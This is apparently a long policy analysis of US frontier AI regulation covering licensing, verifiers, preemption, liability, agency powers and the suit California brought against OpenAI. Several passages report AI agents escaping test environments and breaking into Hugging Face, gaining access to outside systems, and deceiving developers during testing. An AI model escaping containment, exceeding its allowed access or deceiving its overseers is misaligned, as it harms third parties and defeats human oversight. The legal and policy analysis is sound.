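Measurement would remain a problem even with more staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a model. An approval based on poor tests could give the public false confidence. This is a reason to begin with access and reporting, which produce useful information even without an agreed pass mark.

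Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem, though the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write its main rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. Licensing could also delay each new model. That would do harm if the model would help defend computer networks or speed up medical research, and the harm is hard to see because nobody can identify the patients a late model would have helped.

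Critics also worry that regulation will entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers and auditors. For audits, the thresholds largely address this concern. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, tying coverage to large AI investments leaves smaller innovators free to build products instead of doing federal paperwork. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay an auditor. Licensing and limits on progress are harder to defend against this criticism, since a cap on how fast models can improve might preserve the leader's advantage over a competitor catching up.

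Large companies may also influence the rules, a problem known as regulatory capture. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he was "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation." A company's support for a rule doesn't make the rule bad, but with so few firms to regulate, officials will depend on them for technical information and perhaps for future jobs.

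### Private auditors and a FINRA for AI

Private verifiers are one answer to the shortage of government expertise, because they can pay more than the civil service and hire as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would require each verifier to show Commerce its testing methods, staff qualifications and independence from the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete.

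Developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, so verifiers might compete for clients by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. To discourage this, the bill would take away a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the safety benchmark, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults in writing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. It might be better for Commerce to assign verifiers to companies, so that developers couldn't look for a lenient one.

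A self-regulatory body would centralise the work, so developers couldn't shop for a lenient examiner. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that supervises American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public have to join, and the industry funds it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the rules and hears appeals. An AI equivalent, with the Department of Commerce in the SEC's role, could employ specialists and update technical standards faster than a government department.

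A FINRA for AI would reduce the expertise government needs, but by less than its supporters might hope. A single member could dominate it more easily than a broker could dominate FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. A frontier AI body might have fewer than ten, each paying a large share of its budget and employing many of the people qualified to work there. The law would also limit its powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body cannot exercise that much government power alone. Congress would therefore have to leave the final decision to block a model with a public official, who would still need enough expertise to review the private body's advice.

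### The dispute over state law

Preemption has been the hardest political question in these bills. The June draft, which would override state laws for three years, drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

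The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to the subjects the bill regulates. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the override's targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for children, and rules on using AI and on their own purchasing. Their attorneys general could also enforce the federal act.

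Supporters say a developer training one model for the whole country should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Representative Scott Peters praised the July bill for its uniform standards. The argument is strongest when state laws conflict, or when each requires a separate audit of the same model. It is weaker for disclosure, because a company can meet both California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour one by reporting within 72 hours.

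Opponents fear that Congress will replace working state laws with something weaker. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants Congress to require disclosure from developers, called an earlier proposal for a ten-year preemption "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An endorsement of the FRONTIER Act, reproduced by Capitol Releases, included a request that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Without such a provision, developers could go for a year or more with neither a state nor a federal framework requirement.

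In September, Senate negotiators were still offering to trade state powers for federal ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would override state AI laws while creating a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Two days later, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups rejected that kind of trade. The signatories, who ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wanted binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

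Sponsors have since moved towards the coalition's position. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and her Republican co-sponsor, Maloy, wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards. Neither MONITOR nor the revised FRONTIER Act would preempt stronger state laws. This may lose the bills votes, because preemption was their main appeal to companies and members of Congress who dislike state regulation. The July version had three Republican sponsors, but by 4 December Maloy was the only Republican formally backing any of the three new proposals.

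## What can liability reach?

Liability, unlike a licence or an audit, takes effect only after a model has done harm, but the prospect of paying damages can make a developer more careful beforehand. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts warn that American law may not cover an AI agent that causes harm on its own.

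Liability can regulate AI either indirectly or directly. Ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is existing law that applies generally and is mostly made by state judges. It binds a frontier developer in the same way as a trucking company, because liability arises from causing harm. A statute that made developers pay for what their models do would be direct regulation, because the duty would arise from building AI.

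### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is the usual claim. A plaintiff must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care, then that it breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable company. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a developer skips a $1 million test that would have removed a 1% chance of $500 million in damage. The expected harm was $5 million, so skipping the test was probably negligent.

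The plaintiff must also prove causation by showing that the harm would not have happened without the breach of duty and was a reasonably foreseeable result of it. The damage must also be of a kind that the law compensates. Injury and property damage qualify, but courts are reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial losses, which are often the main cost of a cyberattack.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. The plaintiff must show that the product was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused the harm. If the alleged defect is in the design, many states also require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, such as the same model with a filter that blocks requests about pathogens. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have not settled whether an AI model counts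 as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed but did not decide whether the plaintiff had proven it.

Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. A company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the plaintiff has to prove causation and damage but not breach. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants to apply this rule to frontier developers. It argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the companies hold the evidence about training and safety decisions. Courts generally reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that stay highly dangerous even when people do them carefully. Frontier training is uncommon,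 but developers would dispute that it is highly dangerous when done with care.

Suppose a customer uses a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital. Companies generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals, so the hospital would argue that the developer created the danger by supplying the tool. It could show breach by pointing to safeguards that competitors used and this developer did not. Causation would be harder to prove, because the developer would reply that the attacker could have used another model, and that argument could defeat the claim. The developer would also argue that someone else's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation, but courts tend to reject this argument when the crime is exactly what the missing safeguard should have prevented.

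Florida is testing claims of this kind. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the state's suit, filed on 1 June, treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. Causation looks different when the user is the victim, as in a suit described in JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*. It was brought by the parents of a teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after a chatbot allegedly helped him draft a suicide note. They allege defective design and inadequate warnings, and plead each as both negligence and strict liability.

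When a model acts without instruction, there is no criminal between the developer and the victim, and records of the agent's actions may make causation easy to prove. But the model can't be sued because it is not a legal person, and the rule that makes employers liable for their employees was written for humans. The plaintiff must therefore show that the company itself was at fault, for example through weak containment or poor monitoring. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI had tested models with known hacking abilities in an environment they could escape from. Product liability would help it less, because OpenAI had not sold the unreleased prototype.

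Negligence law can reach internal deployment, which some of the bills aimed at developers cover only partly. But it applies only when someone outside the company suffers a loss. If a model deceives its developer during testing and the developer catches the deception before it causes such a loss, nobody has a claim, however alarming the episode.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of a lawsuit would make a company take the right amount of care, and when a regulator should set safety rules in advance. His answer depends on four factors: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

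Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage when companies know more than regulators. This favours liability for frontier AI, since developers know far more about their models than CAISI does. However, a developer that cannot estimate the chance of a disaster will misjudge how much to do to avoid having to pay for one. In a negligence suit, a judge or jury must also decide which precautions were reasonable, and they know less than either the developer or the regulator. Liability may even discourage a company from studying its risks, because a plaintiff could use an internal memo that raises concerns as evidence.

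A developer is more likely to escape a lawsuit when its model's role is hard to trace or when each victim loses little. Hugging Face traced the July attack to OpenAI within days, but investigators of a deliberately released pathogen might never learn that a model had helped design it, let alone which one. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer would have no record of the conversation. Companies can also escape suit when they cause many small losses, because few victims will sue over $50. Class actions and suits by state attorneys general reduce that problem, but they don't help when no one knows which model was involved.

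Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only on cases where something has gone wrong, while audits cost money every year. The advantage is smaller for frontier AI than for most industries, because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to supervise, and a trial about how a company trained and tested a model could last for years.

Shavell concluded that neither liability nor safety regulation is adequate alone and that using both is often best. For AI, that suggests using liability for harms that courts can trace and companies can pay for, and safety rules for the rest. The most serious problem with relying on lawsuits to prevent a catastrophe is that the company must be able to pay for the harm.

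### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer's plan has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion. If the developer has only $20 billion to lose, a court can take no more than that, so the developer's expected cost is 0.01 × $20 billion, or $200 million. The developer therefore ignores four-fifths of the expected harm.

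Now suppose a $500 million precaution would remove the risk entirely. It would save society $1 billion in expected harm, but the developer would save only $200 million and be $300 million worse off. Neither strict liability nor tripled damages would change this, because the developer would already be bankrupt.

A richer company would take more of the risk into account, but no company could pay for the harm in the worst cases. At $10 million per life, which is in the range US agencies have used, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would cause $100 trillion in harm.

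Compulsory insurance would make the developer face more of the cost in advance. With $100 billion of cover, a fair premium for this risk would be at least $1 billion, and an insurer could charge less to a developer that took the $500 million precaution. Smaller policies would help in proportion. A $30 billion policy on top of the company's own $20 billion would raise the company's expected cost to $500 million, the same as the cost of the precaution, so it would be indifferent between taking the precaution and not.

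However, insurers may be unable to provide such cover. Anthropic warned in a November filing for its share offering that a catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Insurers also have no past catastrophes to base prices on, and a badly priced policy would reward the wrong precautions.

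Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to share the cost of an accident that exceeds that coverage. But it caps the industry's liability, at roughly $16 billion in recent years, so it leaves the largest losses uncovered.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, he wants courts to add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. The developer would then pay while it still had the money. Courts usually must find malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

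In the example above, the developer ignores $800 million of expected harm. If the same carelessness has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, a punitive award of $4 billion after each near miss, which the developer could pay, would add the missing $800 million to its expected liability (0.2 × $4 billion).

Such an award would probably conflict with the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely satisfy due process, and in 2007 that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. If the near miss did $2 million of damage, the limit under the first ruling would probably be about $18 million, far below $4 billion. Weil's supporters can cite a case in which the Court allowed judges to consider potential as well as actual harm, but the potential victim in that case was the plaintiff.

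The proposal also depends on jurors making reasonable estimates of the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. It would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, which incident-reporting laws are meant to bring to light. A catastrophe may also happen without a near miss first.

### Liability bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is the most detailed federal proposal. It would create a federal right to sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. The developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it had "exercised all possible care". Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue.

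Some provisions would make it easier to prove a case. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of exactly what went wrong. The court would have to treat a model that broke a safety regulation as defective, but compliance would not be a complete defence. Breaking an agency's safety rules could therefore lead to damages as well as a fine.

The bill would also forbid developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. This ban responds to the Future of Life Institute's complaint that developers push responsibility onto smaller companies. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who pays.

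For frontier AI, the bill is both too broad and too narrow. Its definition of an AI system would cover much ordinary software, but its tests for a dangerous product and a defective design apply at the time of "sale or distribution", which fits badly with a model used only inside the company. Hugging Face might have had to rely on state negligence law, which the bill would leave in force where the two did not conflict.

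Strict liability would still cover developers of open-weight models. A developer is exempt if the harm comes solely from a deployer's "substantial modification", but that excludes any change the developer could reasonably have anticipated. Developers know that people remove the safeguards from open models, so removing them would not exempt the developer. If the developer is insolvent or outside a US court's jurisdiction, the injured person could recover from the deployer instead. An American business that built its product on a foreign open-weight model would then be liable in the foreign developer's place.

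Durbin introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. PolicyRisk records that Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as co-sponsors in March 2026. The bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June, according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*. It will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Durbin is retiring.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would take a similar approach. It would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* reports that the bill would also repeal Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The repeal makes the bill much harder to pass than a liability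 rule alone. The bill was still a discussion draft in late March.

The July break-in shifted attention to agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for new AI regulation, a position at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

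The SAFE AI Act's sponsors emphasised civil penalties, which go to the government, when the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced their outline on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues write that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would do more for people harmed by an escaped agent than for those harmed by a customer who used a model to commit a crime.

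Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The public would learn more about the models, but people harmed by them could find it harder to get compensation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

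The most important current test is a lawsuit that does not depend on any of these bills. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the July attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

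California makes two legal claims, neither of them for ordinary negligence. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and constant monitoring. The company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

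The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that the whole community shares, as when a factory fouls a town's air. California says OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. This claim lets the state act against a continuing risk before a larger disaster, which negligence law generally does not allow.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each loss of control counts as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if each misleading message counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court counted Johnson &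 Johnson's misleading marketing that way and upheld about $302 million in penalties.

OpenAI says that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Common practice would not be a complete defence even in a negligence case, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. But OpenAI can use its new safeguards to argue that any nuisance has ended and that a court order is unnecessary.

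The court has not yet decided whether an attack on one company, together with the risk of more, interferes with a public right. State courts have ruled both ways in earlier nuisance cases. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. California must also prove its factual allegations, including that OpenAI's statements were misleading.

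A group of nonprofits has brought a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging that the companies are building systems they cannot control. The nonprofits want court orders rather than money. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, which will be difficult if their main complaint is about a future catastrophe.

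If California wins the court orders it is seeking, a judge could end up deciding how OpenAI may test its unreleased models. The orders would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have no technical staff like CAISI's to check whether the company was complying.

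## What can agencies do with statutes already on the books?

The president and federal agencies can act on frontier AI without a new law, but only by using powers that Congress has already given them. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, surveyed those powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024). Its short answer was that they could not support a full system of oversight, in which the government would track and license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models.

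The Institute ranked the powers by likely usefulness and found five particularly promising: the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It gave lower rankings to the president's emergency control of communications networks, reviews of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons. The Institute deliberately included options that were unlikely to work, and it declined to estimate whether any of these uses would survive a lawsuit.

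These powers don't give agencies full oversight of AI because Congress wrote each of them for another purpose. Export law, for example, can require a licence to send an item abroad, but it generally doesn't apply to software that anyone can freely download. The FTC can punish a company for breaking a safety promise, but that power doesn't require companies to make one. The Institute also thought that a president should not normally create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress, even where a statute might be read to allow it.

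### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. It has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times, and presidents have used the Act to respond to pandemics and energy shortages. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

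Section 705 of the Act lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the Act. The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence and last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Newsroom America lists a similar recent survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) went much further. It directed Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly what is now called a frontier model. Companies had to describe their training runs and the security around them, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Commerce said it was collecting this information by late January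 2024. That September, it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports.

The order used an old statute to regulate companies directly. It required them to submit the reports before release, and in this respect it covered more than several of the bills now before Congress.

Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. The Institute found this argument legally dubious. It is fairly weak against a reporting requirement, since a company that files a report can go on training its model, but it would be much stronger against an order to stop training. Still, Biden's use of section 705 was unusual. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment, while these reports were to continue indefinitely. Companies also had to report safety test results, which show what a model might do to the public rather than how much the industry can produce. Even ordinary peacetime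 surveys had troubled President George H.W. Bush, who said in 1992 that they would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

No court ruled on the dispute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after the duty had lasted about a year. Commerce never finished its rule, which would have taken longer to undo than the order.

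A future president could bring back the reports only while section 705 is in force, and Congress has been renewing the Act for a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that December's defence bill extended it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the next stopgap funding law (2026) extends it again, to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law on 2 September. The president was still using the Act in late October, when he invoked it for oil (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

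The Act therefore appears to be in force in early December 2026, but close to expiring. Congress had not agreed on another stopgap by 30 November, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a separate bill that would renew the Act for five years.

A few provisions don't expire, including section 708. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying out those agreements. The Institute suggests that frontier developers could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to agree to pause training larger models. Competitors who made such an agreement on their own would risk an antitrust suit.

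The most aggressive option is Title I, which lets the president put government contracts ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials. In theory, Commerce could allocate advanced chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, which would amount to a partial licensing system. The Institute thought this unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the Act to increase the supply of masks and ventilators, not to restrict any industry.

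Whether the Act makes AI safer depends on how the president chooses to use it, because it can also work against a developer's own safeguards. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic supply its models for military uses that the company had ruled out.

### Broken promises and the FTC

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It has no expiry date, covers most for-profit companies and needs no definition of a frontier model. Unfairness and deception have separate tests.

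To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive or actual harm.

Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, then releases one without testing it. The claim was specific and false, so the first two parts of the deception test are easy to prove. The developer would contest the third, materiality, arguing that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality and that hardly anyone reads a safety policy. The FTC could answer that express claims are legally presumed material. Its case would be stronger if the promise had appeared in sales material for hospitals or banks.

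A developer can protect itself from deception claims by promising less. "We aim to test our models" is much harder to break than "we test every model before release", and a company may change its policy if it does so openly and stops advertising the old one. So a company that is honest about a weak policy is safer under deception law than one that falls short of an ambitious policy. California's SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, which the FTC can then compare with their conduct.

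The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair even if the company made no promise about it. Since 1994 the statute has required the FTC to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The July break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model fits parts of this test well. Hugging Face's users had no way to avoid an attack by a model they had never heard of, and better containment would probably have cost little compared with the benefits of the research. The FTC would still have to show that consumers, and not only Hugging Face, had suffered or were likely to suffer substantial injury.

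That requirement makes unfairness a poor tool against catastrophic risk. A 1% chance of killing a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, yet few people would call the disaster "likely". The FTC has argued that a low probability is enough if the possible injury is large. A federal appeals court rejected that reading of "likely" in a preliminary ruling in a 2016 data-security case.

The penalties are also weak at first. A company that breaks section 5 for the first time usually pays no fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's practice of using its main injunction power to recover money for consumers. The agency usually gets an order, often lasting 20 years. The order can require regular outside assessments, and each later violation of it can cost the company more than $50,000. Two decades of assessments would be a bit like a small regulatory regime for a single frontier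 developer, although the FTC could impose it only after finding or alleging a violation.

Section 6(b) of the same Act also lets the FTC demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. It could send similar orders to frontier developers about their internal testing, which would recover some of the information provided by the reports Biden required. But the FTC has fewer specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks than CAISI, so it would need help interpreting the answers.

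For now the administration wants less FTC enforcement on AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the July 2025 White House strategy, notes that the strategy called for a review of FTC actions. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC had originally treated supplying such a tool as a violation. The new commissioners disagreed, and reasoning like theirs would make it harder to pursue a frontier developer over what its customers do.

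### How courts limit broad readings

An agency that used an old statute to regulate AI would probably have to defend its reading in court, and three recent Supreme Court decisions have made that harder.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut carbon emissions by moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The agency relied on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Applying the major questions doctrine, the Court held that a decision of such economic and political significance needed clear authorisation from Congress. The Court was suspicious because the agency had found a sweeping new power in a rarely used provision, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme.

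A licensing system for frontier models under Title I of the Defense Production Act would have both problems, because it would be new and would affect companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI. Challengers would also point to MONITOR and the other bills in Congress as a sign that legislators think the power doesn't exist yet. A one-off survey under section 705 is much safer, because the statute plainly allows the government to ask for information.

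*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller questions too. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Judges may still learn from the agency's expertise, and they must respect any discretion Congress has granted it. The case arose because federal officials had made herring fishermen pay for observers on their boats, under a statute that allowed observers but didn't clearly say these fishermen had to pay. If an agency tried to put evaluators inside AI companies at the companies' expense, judges would likewise have to decide whether the statute it used allowed it to make the companies pay.

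The third decision concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports, among other things, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs. Taxing imports is a separate power, which Congress normally grants explicitly and with limits.

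Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. A challenger in an AI case could win over either group. The three who applied the doctrine also refused to exempt emergencies or foreign affairs from it, so a president could not expect to avoid it by declaring frontier AI a national emergency.

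The Institute's 2024 ranking, which put this Act third, needs some adjustment after the ruling. The Act still expressly lets the president block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, which may support controls on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The power is of little use against an American developer training a model for its own use in an American data centre, because there may be no foreign interest.

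None of this constrains the government unless somebody sues. A developer that wants federal contracts or export approvals may go along with a request that no court would enforce, as OpenAI did when it limited the release of GPT-5.6. Such influence can be quick and useful in an emergency, but it varies with the company's relations with the White House and isn't set out in a rule the public can read.

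### Conditions on federal grants

The government can also attach conditions to its funding. The Institute notes that the government could write tracking or licensing terms into subsidy contracts under the Defense Production Act. But the largest AI developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, so they could decline a subsidy. States depend far more on federal money, and the Trump administration has tried to use funding conditions to stop them from regulating AI.

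The money came from Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. After the administration cut the cost of the states' plans, roughly half was left over. In an order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for leftover money meant for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. He also told other agencies to look for grants they could attach similar conditions to.

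Congress may put conditions on grants to states, within limits the Supreme Court has set. In 1987 the Court let Congress withhold 5% of some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The condition must be clear when the state accepts the money, must relate to the purpose of the grant and must not be so costly to refuse that it amounts to coercion. An agency also needs authority from Congress to add the condition.

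Coercion is probably the weakest argument against the BEAD condition. California's allocation was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of what the state spends in a year. In 2012 the Supreme Court found coercion when states stood to lose health funding worth more than 10% of their budgets. The states have better arguments about clarity and authority. They joined a broadband programme whose statute had nothing to do with AI, and learned of the condition four years later. The Senate had also rejected a very similar condition in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision tying broadband money to a pause in state AI regulation.

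This episode should concern supporters of indirect regulation. An administration can use a broadband grant for purposes that have little to do with broadband, and it can discourage a law like SB 53 this way as easily as a future administration could encourage safety testing.

### The White House accord

The administration's main response to the risks of frontier models is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are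 not among the six.

The two-page accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intended) during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could give them an antitrust defence, but only if they follow its procedures.

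As written, the accord covers more of a model's life cycle than many laws do. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models gained access to outside systems during testing, and the accord's terms on training and hacking apply to that problem.

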